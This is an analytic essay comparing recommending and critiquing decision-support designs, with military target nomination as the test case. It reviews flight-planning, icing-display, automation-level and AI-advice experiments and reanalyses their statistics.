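# Recommending versus critiquing designs for decision-support systems, with target nomination as the test case

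## Two roles for a decision aid, and what target nomination involves

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that helps a person choose a course of action but leaves the choice to them. Doctors use such systems to select drugs, airline dispatchers to route flights, and military staffs to compare plans. The software can propose a solution for the person to accept, change or reject, or it can wait until the person has a solution and then report possible faults in it. Both kinds of aid may use the same database and rules, but they differ in whether the software or the person commits to a solution first.

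A recommending aid shows its own solution before the person has settled on one. A critiquing aid, or critic, takes a person's proposed solution and reports possible faults in it. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency, makes the same distinction based on what each system takes as input. An expert system, an older term for software that reasons from stored specialist rules, takes a description of the problem and returns a solution. A critic also takes the user's solution, and returns a critique of it.

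### One prescription, two aids

An invented case illustrates both designs. A woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, comes to a clinic with a bladder infection. If the clinic has a recommending aid, the doctor enters the diagnosis and the screen shows an antibiotic, nitrofurantoin, with a dose and duration. The doctor accepts it or picks something else.

If the clinic has a critic, the screen shows nothing at that point. The doctor weighs the options and orders a different common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The software checks the order against the patient's record, finds the warfarin, and displays an alert, a critic's message that something in the person's solution may be wrong. The alert warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by keeping the original order, perhaps with extra blood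 tests.

Some critics work out their own solutions. ATTENDING, a critic for anaesthesia that Irandoust describes, breaks the doctor's plan into goals and subgoals and evaluates each with its own solution generator, while JANUS, a critic for kitchen design, applies rules that identify bad arrangements of the units. Some critics also suggest an alternative after reporting a fault. They are all still critics because the person's solution came first. By the same test, even a dose that the order form fills in by default is a recommendation. The person's commitment can also be partial, since a critic may examine one line of a plan while the person is still writing the rest.

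The order of events affects how much knowledge the software needs. A recommending aid needs enough to build a whole answer, but a critic can be useful with a single rule, much as a spelling checker can find a misspelt word without being able to write the letter. Irandoust regards this as a main reason to prefer critics in fields where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge beforehand. This argument is based on how critics are designed, and the same design means they may miss errors their rules don't cover, as when a spelling checker marks no errors on a page of nonsense.

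Software that only calculates the consequences of a person's plan is easy to confuse with a critic. Suppose a doctor enters a dose and a program displays the expected drug level in the blood. Like a critic, the program responds to the doctor's own solution, but it returns only a number, and the doctor must judge whether that level is dangerous. If the designers add a message that appears when the dose exceeds a set limit, the program becomes a critic.

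The other close comparison is a second human reader, such as a pharmacist who reviews a doctor's order. The pharmacist also starts from the doctor's solution and looks for faults, but can telephone the ward, ask the patient what else she takes, and object to something that no rule covers. Software applies the same checks to every order at any hour, but only the checks that somebody built into it or that it acquired in training, and only to the information it receives.

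### Four terms for what goes wrong

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not foresee or model. For example, nitrofurantoin works poorly in patients whose kidneys are failing, and an aid that ignores kidney function will recommend it to them anyway. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants, as when a doctor follows that recommendation despite having a laboratory report of kidney failure.

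A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the doctor prescribes the nitrofurantoin. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, another clinic prescribed the warfarin and the record does not list it, so no alert appears, and a doctor who would once have asked about other medicines signs the order.

Brittleness is a property of the software and automation bias is a tendency in the person, so either can exist without the other. A doctor who followed a wrong recommendation with no laboratory report and no reason to suspect kidney trouble would make a commission error without any automation bias. The distinction affects the remedy, because better training may help a doctor who ignores evidence but does little for one who never had it.

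A recommending aid mostly exposes its user to commission errors, because it shows an answer before the user has formed one. Experiments with airline flight planners have measured how strongly a poor answer can sway the user. A critic mostly exposes its user to omission errors, because the user may take the absence of an alert as approval. But a critic can also lead to commission errors, as when a doctor drops a good prescription after a mistaken alert.

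### How staff nominate a target

Target nomination is the formal proposal, made before approval, to strike a particular object or person. The fullest public account of the US process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations in which several armed services fight under one joint force commander. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the services still teach the same sequence. In a ten-day course, students develop targets, list and rank them, and brief the result for a commander's approval.

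The work begins with target development. Analysts and targeting specialists study an adversary's systems, such as its air defences or fuel supply, to find the parts whose loss would serve the commander's objectives. A target can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. When analysts identify a possible target, they open an electronic target folder for intelligence, planning and legal information about it. When the folder meets a set standard, the target joins a list of candidates.

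The commander can then ask for vetting, in which intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the staff have characterised the target properly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and intend it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use alongside the military one. They warn against vetting every target, since that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the hardest cases. If an agency replies with doubts, the commander learns how uncertain the case is but is not bound by the reply.

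A target validation board or similar body then checks that the candidate fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may use force). Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted target list if restrictions apply to them. The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for validation and may delegate it.

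Validation only makes a target eligible for engagement. For each planning period, the commanders of the air, land, maritime and other components nominate the validated targets they want engaged. National agencies, supporting commands and the joint commander's staff may also nominate targets. The air component normally merges these nominations into one draft list in order of priority. Doctrine also uses "nomination" for a much earlier step, when analysts first propose an entity for further study as a possible target.

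The joint force commander decides whether to approve the draft list, reject it or approve it with changes. Before that decision, staff match weapons to targets and carry out collateral damage estimation, the set procedure for estimating the harm a planned strike may cause to civilians and civilian objects. An approved target may still not be struck, because aircraft can run short and priorities can change.

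This sequence describes deliberate targeting, which deals with targets planned in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find too late for the planned cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. A crew or an operations centre detects something, identifies and locates it, tracks it, decides whether and how to engage it, strikes and assesses the result. Validation is part of the decision to engage and sometimes takes only minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of targeting, but acknowledge that staff may know less about a dynamic target before the strike. A critic that needs an hour to search other databases could therefore be useful for deliberate targeting but too slow for much dynamic targeting.

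### Where software could propose and where it could check

Software could take either role at every step. The table lists possibilities and does not describe systems in service.

| Step | Who does it | What a recommending aid could propose | What a critic could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Analysts and targeteers, with partner agencies | An object or person as a possible target | Gaps and contradictions in the folder an analyst has compiled |
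| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies | A judgement of what the object is used for | Intelligence that conflicts with the analyst's judgement |
| Validation | A validation board, under the commander's authority | A finding that the target is valid | A conflict with guidance, the rules of engagement or the no-strike list |
| Nomination | Component commands, agencies and the commander's staff | A ranked set of targets for the period | Nominated targets whose evidence has aged since validation |
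| Approval | The joint force commander | Which nominations to approve | Changes since the board last saw the target |

The no-strike list in the third row is a register of places protected from attack, such as hospitals and schools.

A nomination is a solution that a person has already committed to, so an aid can critique it without changing who proposes targets. An aid that recommends targets at the development step changes much more. If software proposes a building and an analyst accepts it, the board and the commander receive it as the analyst's nomination and may not see that software proposed it. Even without software, a nomination reaches the board as a finished proposal, and the board has to resist being swayed by it, much as a doctor does with a recommending aid. The question of who commits first therefore needs a separate answer for each person in the chain. The same aid can act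 as a critic for the analyst who wrote the nomination and, when it reports no problems, as a recommender for the commander who reads that report.

### An invented campaign of 1,000 nominations

Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets in one campaign, and 960 of the nominations are sound and 40 are flawed. In some of the flawed nominations, staff have misidentified the object. Others rest on outdated information or concern a protected site. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of any real force's error rate.

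A commander who approved all 1,000 unread would be right 96 times in 100 but catch none of the flaws. An officer who reviewed them in batches of 25 would see one flawed nomination per batch on average, and if the flaws were spread at random, more than a third of the batches would have none. Long runs of sound nominations give a reviewer little practice at finding bad ones and good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

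Flaws in a nomination are also hard to see. A nomination gives an object's location, description and function, and a reason why striking it serves the commander's objectives. A flawed nomination gives all of these too, but some of the information is wrong, and nobody can tell that from the record alone.

A nomination can identify the wrong object. Cameras and other sensors can usually establish an object's position, size and shape, but its function is harder to determine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call functional characteristics "often difficult to discern" and expect analysts to infer them from known facts. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* uses the example of a building that might be an insurgent group's weapons cache or a general store that only civilians visit. Both have walls, a roof and people carrying boxes. The nomination will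 label the building a "weapons cache" whether or not it is one. If two reports support that label but both come from one mistaken informant, a reader will think there are two sources unless the folder shows where each report originated.

Outdated information has a similar effect. A command post may have been in a house on Monday and gone by Thursday, but the text placing it there stays the same. A date in the folder helps only if a reader looks for it and knows how quickly that sort of target moves. Staff update the no-strike list continuously, but families may move into an empty school before anyone records them, or the list may show a clinic under another name or at slightly different coordinates.

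Missing such a flaw can do harm well beyond the strike itself. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, reports a warning in the Pentagon's manual on target development that, in extreme cases, a lack of diligence can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

A critic that reads only the nomination can find a missing date, or coordinates that fall on a listed hospital. But to find that a building labelled a "weapons cache" is actually a shop, it needs evidence that the nominating staff did not have or did not use.

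## Judging the risk of a single recommendation from the flight-planning experiments

In the early 1990s a research group centred on Ohio State University measured how strongly a ready-made answer sways expert airline pilots during en-route flight planning. This means changing the route of an aircraft already in the air because of a storm, a closed runway or a medical emergency. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots the same four problems and varied only how much the computer proposed and when.

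### Three versions of one planning tool

The Flight-Planning Test Bed software ran on two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route, and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed turbulence and fuel figures for each leg of the route, and compared up to four routes by arrival time and remaining fuel. Smith and McCoy (1991) explain in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project, that the software simulated the speed and fuel use of a 757 so that its figures would not clash with what pilots expected.

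In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that airways connect. The computer then filled in the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The on-request version added a second tool, which let the pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed its own route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan. It chose that route by allowing no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told these pilots they could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own.

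The on-request and automatic versions were both recommending aids. The sketching version, apart from the altitudes, only calculated consequences.

Ten pilots, assigned at random, used each version. All were men from eight major airlines, and they had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and all took the four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots using each version chose the direction the computer proposed or would have proposed, and how many drew up detailed routes in more than one direction around the storm.

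| Case | What the count covers | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Went north, the more efficient side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Explored more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Explored more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
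| 4 | Went north, as the computer proposed | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Two cases in which the computer's route was sound

In Case 1 the aircraft had just left Portland for the Chicago area when a line of thunderstorms formed across its path. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it had to go around. All 30 pilots went north. In each of the two recommending versions, nine of ten pilots chose exactly the route the computer proposed, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

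Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one decision partway along the northern route. At a certain fix, a pilot could turn south towards the destination or continue east and turn later. A sketcher had to choose the next fix himself, so he zoomed in on that part of the map. He then saw that the early turn ran near the storm's forecast position, which led him to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who asked that question tended to choose the later turn.

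Eighteen of the 20 pilots whose version made recommendations never faced that choice. They looked at the finished route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a later study of decision support for pilots, describes the same contrast as one between reasoning backward from a recommendation and reasoning forward from the situation.

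This account is well supported, because the sketching tool made pilots look at that part of the map and their spoken remarks show them worrying about the forecast. But it does not show that the recommendation did harm, since Layton and colleagues judged all the northern routes reasonable. Two sketchers did slightly worse, because they left the original route at a later fix than they should have and lost fuel.

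The researchers had predicted that pilots who were shown a route would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee that this would matter in Case 1. They admit that they overlooked the uncertainty there, much as the pilots did. They conclude that designers need detailed predictions for particular scenarios, and trials to catch what those predictions miss.

In Case 2, a solid line of storms lay between Oakland and Joliet, near Chicago. The southern end of the line looked smaller, which made a southern detour attractive, but the winds favoured a northern route. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never displayed the winds. All ten pilots in the automatic version went north, as did nine in the on-request version, because the program included the winds in its calculation whether or not the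 pilots looked at them.

More exploration did not prevent this mistake. Eight sketchers drew detailed routes both north and south, twice as many pilots as in the automatic version, but some still chose the slower side. Without the wind data, a pilot can compare two routes only on the information he has, and the arrival times the software calculated did not persuade everyone.

### A poor recommendation between two storms

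Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the software would give bad advice. The aircraft had left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and real weather data showed thunderstorms scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. With its limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the program proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, extremely close to the forecast position of one. Summer storms in Texas change quickly and the two could have merged, so a western route was the better choice.

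The program's proposal of the eastern route is a clear case of brittleness, because the program treated the forecast as certain. The gap would stay open if the storms stayed exactly where the forecast put them, but the program could not represent the possibility that they would not.

One pilot in the sketching group, three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith and McCoy report that the four in the automatic group concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice. They had the knowledge to reject the route but did not apply it in time.

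The pilots had looked at the alternatives before accepting the computer's route. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group drew up detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group, and all 30 pilots displayed the radar. One pilot in the automatic group compared the computer's route with the original, studied the weather and sketched a western route. He then saw moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the western route, so he rejected it and went back to the computer's route. Several others also rejected the western route on a single criterion, saw no other candidate and took the eastern one because it was the only one left.

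A pilot with the on-request version found similar turbulence on his western route, so he raised the altitude of the affected leg, checked the routes again and flew west. The first pilot could have tried the same, since his aircraft could fly at 33,000 feet. The first pilot's test also favoured the computer's route, because the program had chosen that route for its lack of forecast turbulence, and checking a proposal against the criterion that produced it will usually confirm it.

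Planning leg by leg can also lead to a bad route, as it did for the one sketcher who went east. He zoomed in near Denver and saw storms just south of Pueblo, but he was mistakenly looking at the forecast instead of the current weather, which showed none there. He chose a fix farther east to avoid them, then picked each following fix in the same way, until his route ran between the two severe storms. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. The close-up view, which had made pilots cautious in Case 1, contributed to the worst choice in Case 3. In the debriefing he, too, said the western route was clearly preferable.

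Sketching was also hard work, with two sketchers each making six attempts before settling on a route. Another went around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. He was one of the nine sketchers who avoided the bad route, so that count includes plans no airline would have wanted.

Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with one storm near Dallas, had no clear right answer. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel but lay in the direction the storm was moving. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, against five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to mean much. A third of the 30 pilots went south, accepting the extra time and fuel for a wider safety margin. Layton and colleagues argue from this that users should be able to build their own alternatives even when a computer offers one, because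 experienced pilots weigh the same risk differently.

### Why "overreliance" explains little

Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" and similar labels for the behavior of pilots in the automatic group "rather shallow" for two main reasons. The label implies that pilots accepted the computer's route blindly, when nearly all of them had looked for alternatives in Case 3. It also gives a designer nothing to work on. The obvious remedy for too much trust is to tell pilots to trust the software less, but that warning would not have made anyone zoom in on the fix in Case 1 or try a higher altitude in Case 3.

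The researchers do not really dispute the objection that the pilots still showed automation bias. They argue that the same pilots, with the same training and weather data, would probably have behaved differently with a different tool. The random assignment supports this argument, at least for Case 1.

Layton and colleagues draw several design proposals from their explanation, though they tested none of them. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold its own suggestion in that situation. They caution that a pilot may fixate on the two or three routes on the screen and miss a better one that the computer never found.

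Smith and McCoy make a related criticism of the rule that designers should keep a person "in the loop", meaning involved in each decision. The reason for the rule is that designers make mistakes, but users make them too. Smith and McCoy would instead ask questions about the particular system, such as which situations can arise, how the computer will perform in each, how different people will perform with it, and how serious the results will be if those predictions are wrong.

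### What ten pilots per version can establish

The result that has most impressed readers of this study comes from Case 3, where four pilots using the automatic design accepted a poor plan, compared with one using the sketching design. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it is based on only five pilots. If one more pilot using the sketching design had accepted the plan, the ratio would have been two to one.

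Layton and colleagues give significance tests for the route choices in Cases 1 and 2 but none for Case 3. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, fills the gap. Start from the fact that five of these 20 pilots chose the bad route, and suppose that the version made no difference. There are 15,504 ways to pick five pilots out of 20. In 2,100 of them, four of the five come from the automatic group and one from the sketching group. In another 252, all five come from the automatic group. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large in the same direction with probability

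(2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.15.

The two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which doubles the figure to about 0.30. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when this figure is below 0.05.

The one-sided figure of 0.15 is still too high, though one could defend it because the researchers predicted the direction beforehand. The result is also weak with the on-request pilots added. Seven of the 20 pilots with a recommending version then took the eastern route, against one of ten sketchers, and the two-sided probability is about 0.21. For comparison, the same test on the two and nine pilots in Case 1 gives about 0.005.

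The true rate for pilots like these could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% given four of ten, and from under 1% to 45% given one of ten (exact 95% intervals). The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with a far larger one than the study observed. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require many more than ten pilots per version.

The on-request figure is also inconsistent between reports. In December 1991, with 27 pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that none of nine on-request pilots had made the bad choice. The final count was three of ten, and one more pilot cannot explain the difference. The earlier count may have included only pilots who later disowned the route, while the final one included everyone who flew it. The figures for sketching and automatic display barely changed between the reports, so the comparison between those two versions is safer to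 use.

Case 1 gives good evidence that showing a route changes what experienced pilots look at and how much they think about uncertainty. Case 3 makes it plausible that this change leads them into bad decisions, and the pilots' own remarks add support, but the counts alone do not establish it.

### The repetition with airline dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff on the ground who plan flights and help crews change them. It was otherwise identical to the experiment with pilots. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report on both groups. They conclude that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can affect how that person assesses the situation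 and compares solutions. If the recommendation is poor, it can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision.

The abstract of the 1997 paper gives no counts for each version, so it confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. The 57 participants include the 30 pilots from the earlier study, so the new evidence comes from the 27 dispatchers. Dispatchers do a different job, which makes the effect less likely to be peculiar to pilots. But they used the same software and cases, and mostly the same researchers ran the study.

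A repetition on this scale could not have settled Case 3 by itself. Suppose that ten dispatchers per version had split exactly as the pilots did. The combined result would have been eight of 20 against two of 20, and Fisher's test would still give a probability of about 0.065. (This split is invented.)

### Weighing the risk against the help

The researchers chose a situation for Case 3 in which the software would give poor advice. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a recommendation is bad, but not how often that happens. Judging the risk of a real aid requires knowing both.

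Suppose an airline reroutes 1,000 flights a year around storms, and the software proposes a poor route for 40 of them. If the rates from Case 3 held exactly, crews who sketched their own routes would fly the poor route on four of those flights, and crews who saw the proposal first would fly it on 16, or 12 more. If the other 960 flights all resembled Case 2, four in ten sketching crews would choose the slower side of the storm. That would delay 384 flights by eight minutes each, or about 51 hours in total.

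Whether 12 dangerous routes outweigh 51 hours of delay depends on how dangerous the routes are, but most airlines would accept the delay to avoid them. If the software erred in only one flight in 1,000, the same rates would produce less than one additional bad route a year, and the recommending aid would look much better. Both calculations rely on the uncertain Case 3 rates.

The experiment also did not test a critic, the alternative that matters most for choosing between the two designs. When the one sketcher drew his route between the two storms, the software calculated his fuel but did not criticize the route.

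The warning that Layton and colleagues propose would have been a critic. A single rule might have been enough, such as "warn if the route passes between two severe storms within a set distance of each other". It would have applied both to a route the pilot sketched and to one the computer proposed. It would also have raised alerts on some safe routes, and the experiment does not show how pilots would have responded to those alerts. Evidence on a working critic has to come from other fields, starting with blood banks.

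## Checking whether that risk carries over to other tasks

Pilots planning a flight have several minutes to compare routes, and the evidence suggesting that a poor suggestion misleads them comes from ten people per version. Other researchers have made a cleaner comparison by giving some people an aid that describes the situation and others an aid that tells them what to do, with both aids wrong some of the time. An aid that only describes is not a critic, but like a critic it leaves the person to commit first, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing a ready-made answer.

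### Ice warnings that describe and ice warnings that instruct

Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the crew may have only seconds to respond. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two aids for this situation with 27 pilots. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed what action to take. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

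Either display helped pilots handle the ice when its information was accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate aid did worse than pilots with none. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid.

This result strengthens the one from flight planning, because the participants were again professionals but the task was fast and physical. The groups were just as small, however. A false status display can also mislead a pilot, but a false command probably does more damage because it removes a step at which the pilot might notice the error. A pilot who reads that ice is forming in a certain place still has to work out a response, and may find that the report does not fit the way the aircraft is handling.

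### Pooling 18 experiments

The broadest test of the pattern is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, later disputed it. The meta-analysis divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. The hypothesis is that a higher degree improves results while the software works and worsens them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

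For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the aid by degree of automation and again by the results achieved with them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if every step up in automation went with a better result, −1 if every step up went with a worse one, and 0 if there was no pattern.

While the automation worked, the average tau for performance was 0.51, which is strong evidence of a benefit. After the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average tau for performance was −0.34 (p = 0.031). The average tau for situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on, was −0.29 (p = 0.049). The harm appeared most likely when a design moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which is also the difference between a status display and a command display.

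Two of the 18 experiments used tasks close to targeting. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman simulated a sensor-to-shooter task, in which people match what sensors have detected with weapons that could strike it. In both experiments, performance while the aid worked rose with the degree of automation (tau was 0.71 for aircraft identification and 0.84 for the sensor-to-shooter task).

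Only nine of the 18 experiments contribute to the figure for breakdowns, and neither these two nor the icing experiment is among them. The figure also covers aids that stop working, not aids that give wrong advice. People know when their aid has stopped working, whereas a wrong recommendation appears on a screen that looks normal. The average of −0.34 is therefore better evidence about lost practice and attention than about commission errors.

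Tau also doesn't measure effect size. An aid that saves one second and one that prevents half of all errors can both score 1 if the order of the versions is the same.

### The objection from complex workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants and other process industries, doubt that results from students transfer to those settings. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. In one of those four, the participants were military personnel working outside their own speciality.

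When they look at these four separately, the pattern largely disappears. Experienced air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures, and the military personnel did worse with more automation even when the automation worked. Only the icing experiment showed the expected benefit. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness, which was the opposite of the prediction.

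Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that "degree of automation" describes real equipment poorly. A flight deck has an autopilot, automatic throttles and a flight management computer, and pilots combine them in ways that don't fit on a single scale. According to a working group that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and dropped them after using them in training and operations. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may give useful predictions for simple work, but they object to applying it to complex work without any warning.

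Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but their table cannot show that the trade-off is absent from complex work. Testing for it requires cases in which the aid fails. Among the experiments in the table, only the one with air traffic controllers has a score for people taking over after a breakdown, and the nuclear study has none. The icing experiment has a perfect score for routine benefit and blanks in the other columns. That experiment, with airline pilots in a full simulator, found that wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. This finding is the best evidence for the trade-off among professionals, but it is missing from the table because the meta-analysis had no column for it.

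Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model against David Kaber, another human-factors researcher, whose doubts about levels of automation had also prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's paper. Wickens argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design, but he does not supply the missing experiments with professionals.

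The dispute matters less to someone choosing an aid than it may seem, because Jamieson and Skraaning attack a general scale on which more automation predicts more harm. The choice between displaying an answer and withholding it does not depend on that scale, and the evidence from pilots is directly relevant to that choice.

### How a recommendation changes the standard of evidence

Recent experiments with AI advice measure how much evidence people demand before they say yes, which older experiments mostly did not. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI's output came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time.

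Benk and Miller randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's yes-or-no answer, a third saw that answer with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth had hypothesis-driven support, which let people explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no answer. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

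The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true cases from false ones (sensitivity, d′) from the amount of evidence the person requires (the criterion, c). Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts and F the share of absent themes that the person wrongly accepts. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A high c means a strict standard.

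In an invented example, Anna accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of absent ones, so her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0. Ben accepts 90% and 34%, so his d′ is 1.69 and his c is −0.43. They are about equally good at telling real themes from absent ones, but Ben accepts themes more readily.

Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity, but the criterion did differ. Without AI it was 1.16, which is very strict. It was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploring tools. With hypothesis-driven support it was lower by 0.09, which was not significantly different from having no AI.

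If sensitivity were 1, a value chosen here for illustration, the drop of 0.34 would raise the share of real themes accepted from about 25% to 37% and the share of absent themes accepted from about 5% to 9%. Most of these participants were already too strict, so a lower standard did them no harm overall. In target nomination, the same shift would mean approving more sound nominations and nearly twice as many flawed ones, and wrongly approving a target does not do the same harm as wrongly rejecting one.

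The evidence for hypothesis-driven support is weaker than the significance tests suggest. It differs from a recommendation without an explanation by only 0.10, and the standard error of each group's estimate is 0.06, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The gap of 0.25 between hypothesis-driven support and a recommendation with an explanation is more convincing. It suggests that explanations can make a recommendation more persuasive without making people better at judging it.

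Benk and Miller also write that experts are as susceptible as novices. They base this on a study of lay people recruited online, in which those who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity but no stricter criterion. The experiments with pilots are better evidence that professional experience does not protect people.

### Advice that is wrong four times in ten

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured separately how people respond to good and bad advice. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every version of each experiment. In one experiment, 100 participants worked out the missing panel in visual patterns. In another, 80 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each version had 20 people. Neither task requires professional knowledge, so the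 results are about general reasoning, not experts at work.

The table shows how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong, which Cohen and colleagues call error recovery.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Recovered when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation written by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
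| Visual puzzles | The AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the visual puzzles, people without AI got only 24.6% right, so even advice this unreliable more than doubled accuracy. The difference in recovery between the versions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues do not give the unaided group's score on just the four puzzles the AI got wrong, so readers cannot tell how much the wrong answers hurt performance.

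On the logic questions, the language model's explanations raised both agreement with right answers and recovery from wrong ones, which suggests that more persuasive advice does not always make errors harder to catch. This is probably because a logic question contains all the evidence needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. An explanation of a picture is harder to check, and an explanation of why a building is a weapons cache would be harder still, because the facts that could refute it may not be in the folder. Even with the best version, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

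Cohen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles before they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw it. Adding an explanation did not change their accuracy but raised their confidence. For each additional point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they switched to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. Committing to an answer first does give people some resistance to advice, but much of that resistance was a mistake here, because only 37% of first answers were right and the AI's past accuracy was about 76%.

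### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

A designer could keep recommendations but have the software stay silent in some cases, as the flight-planning researchers proposed for routes near a developing storm. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to selective advice. Participants made personal finance decisions with help from an AI. It advised some participants on every decision. For others, it withheld advice on some decisions and explained that it advised selectively. Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct.

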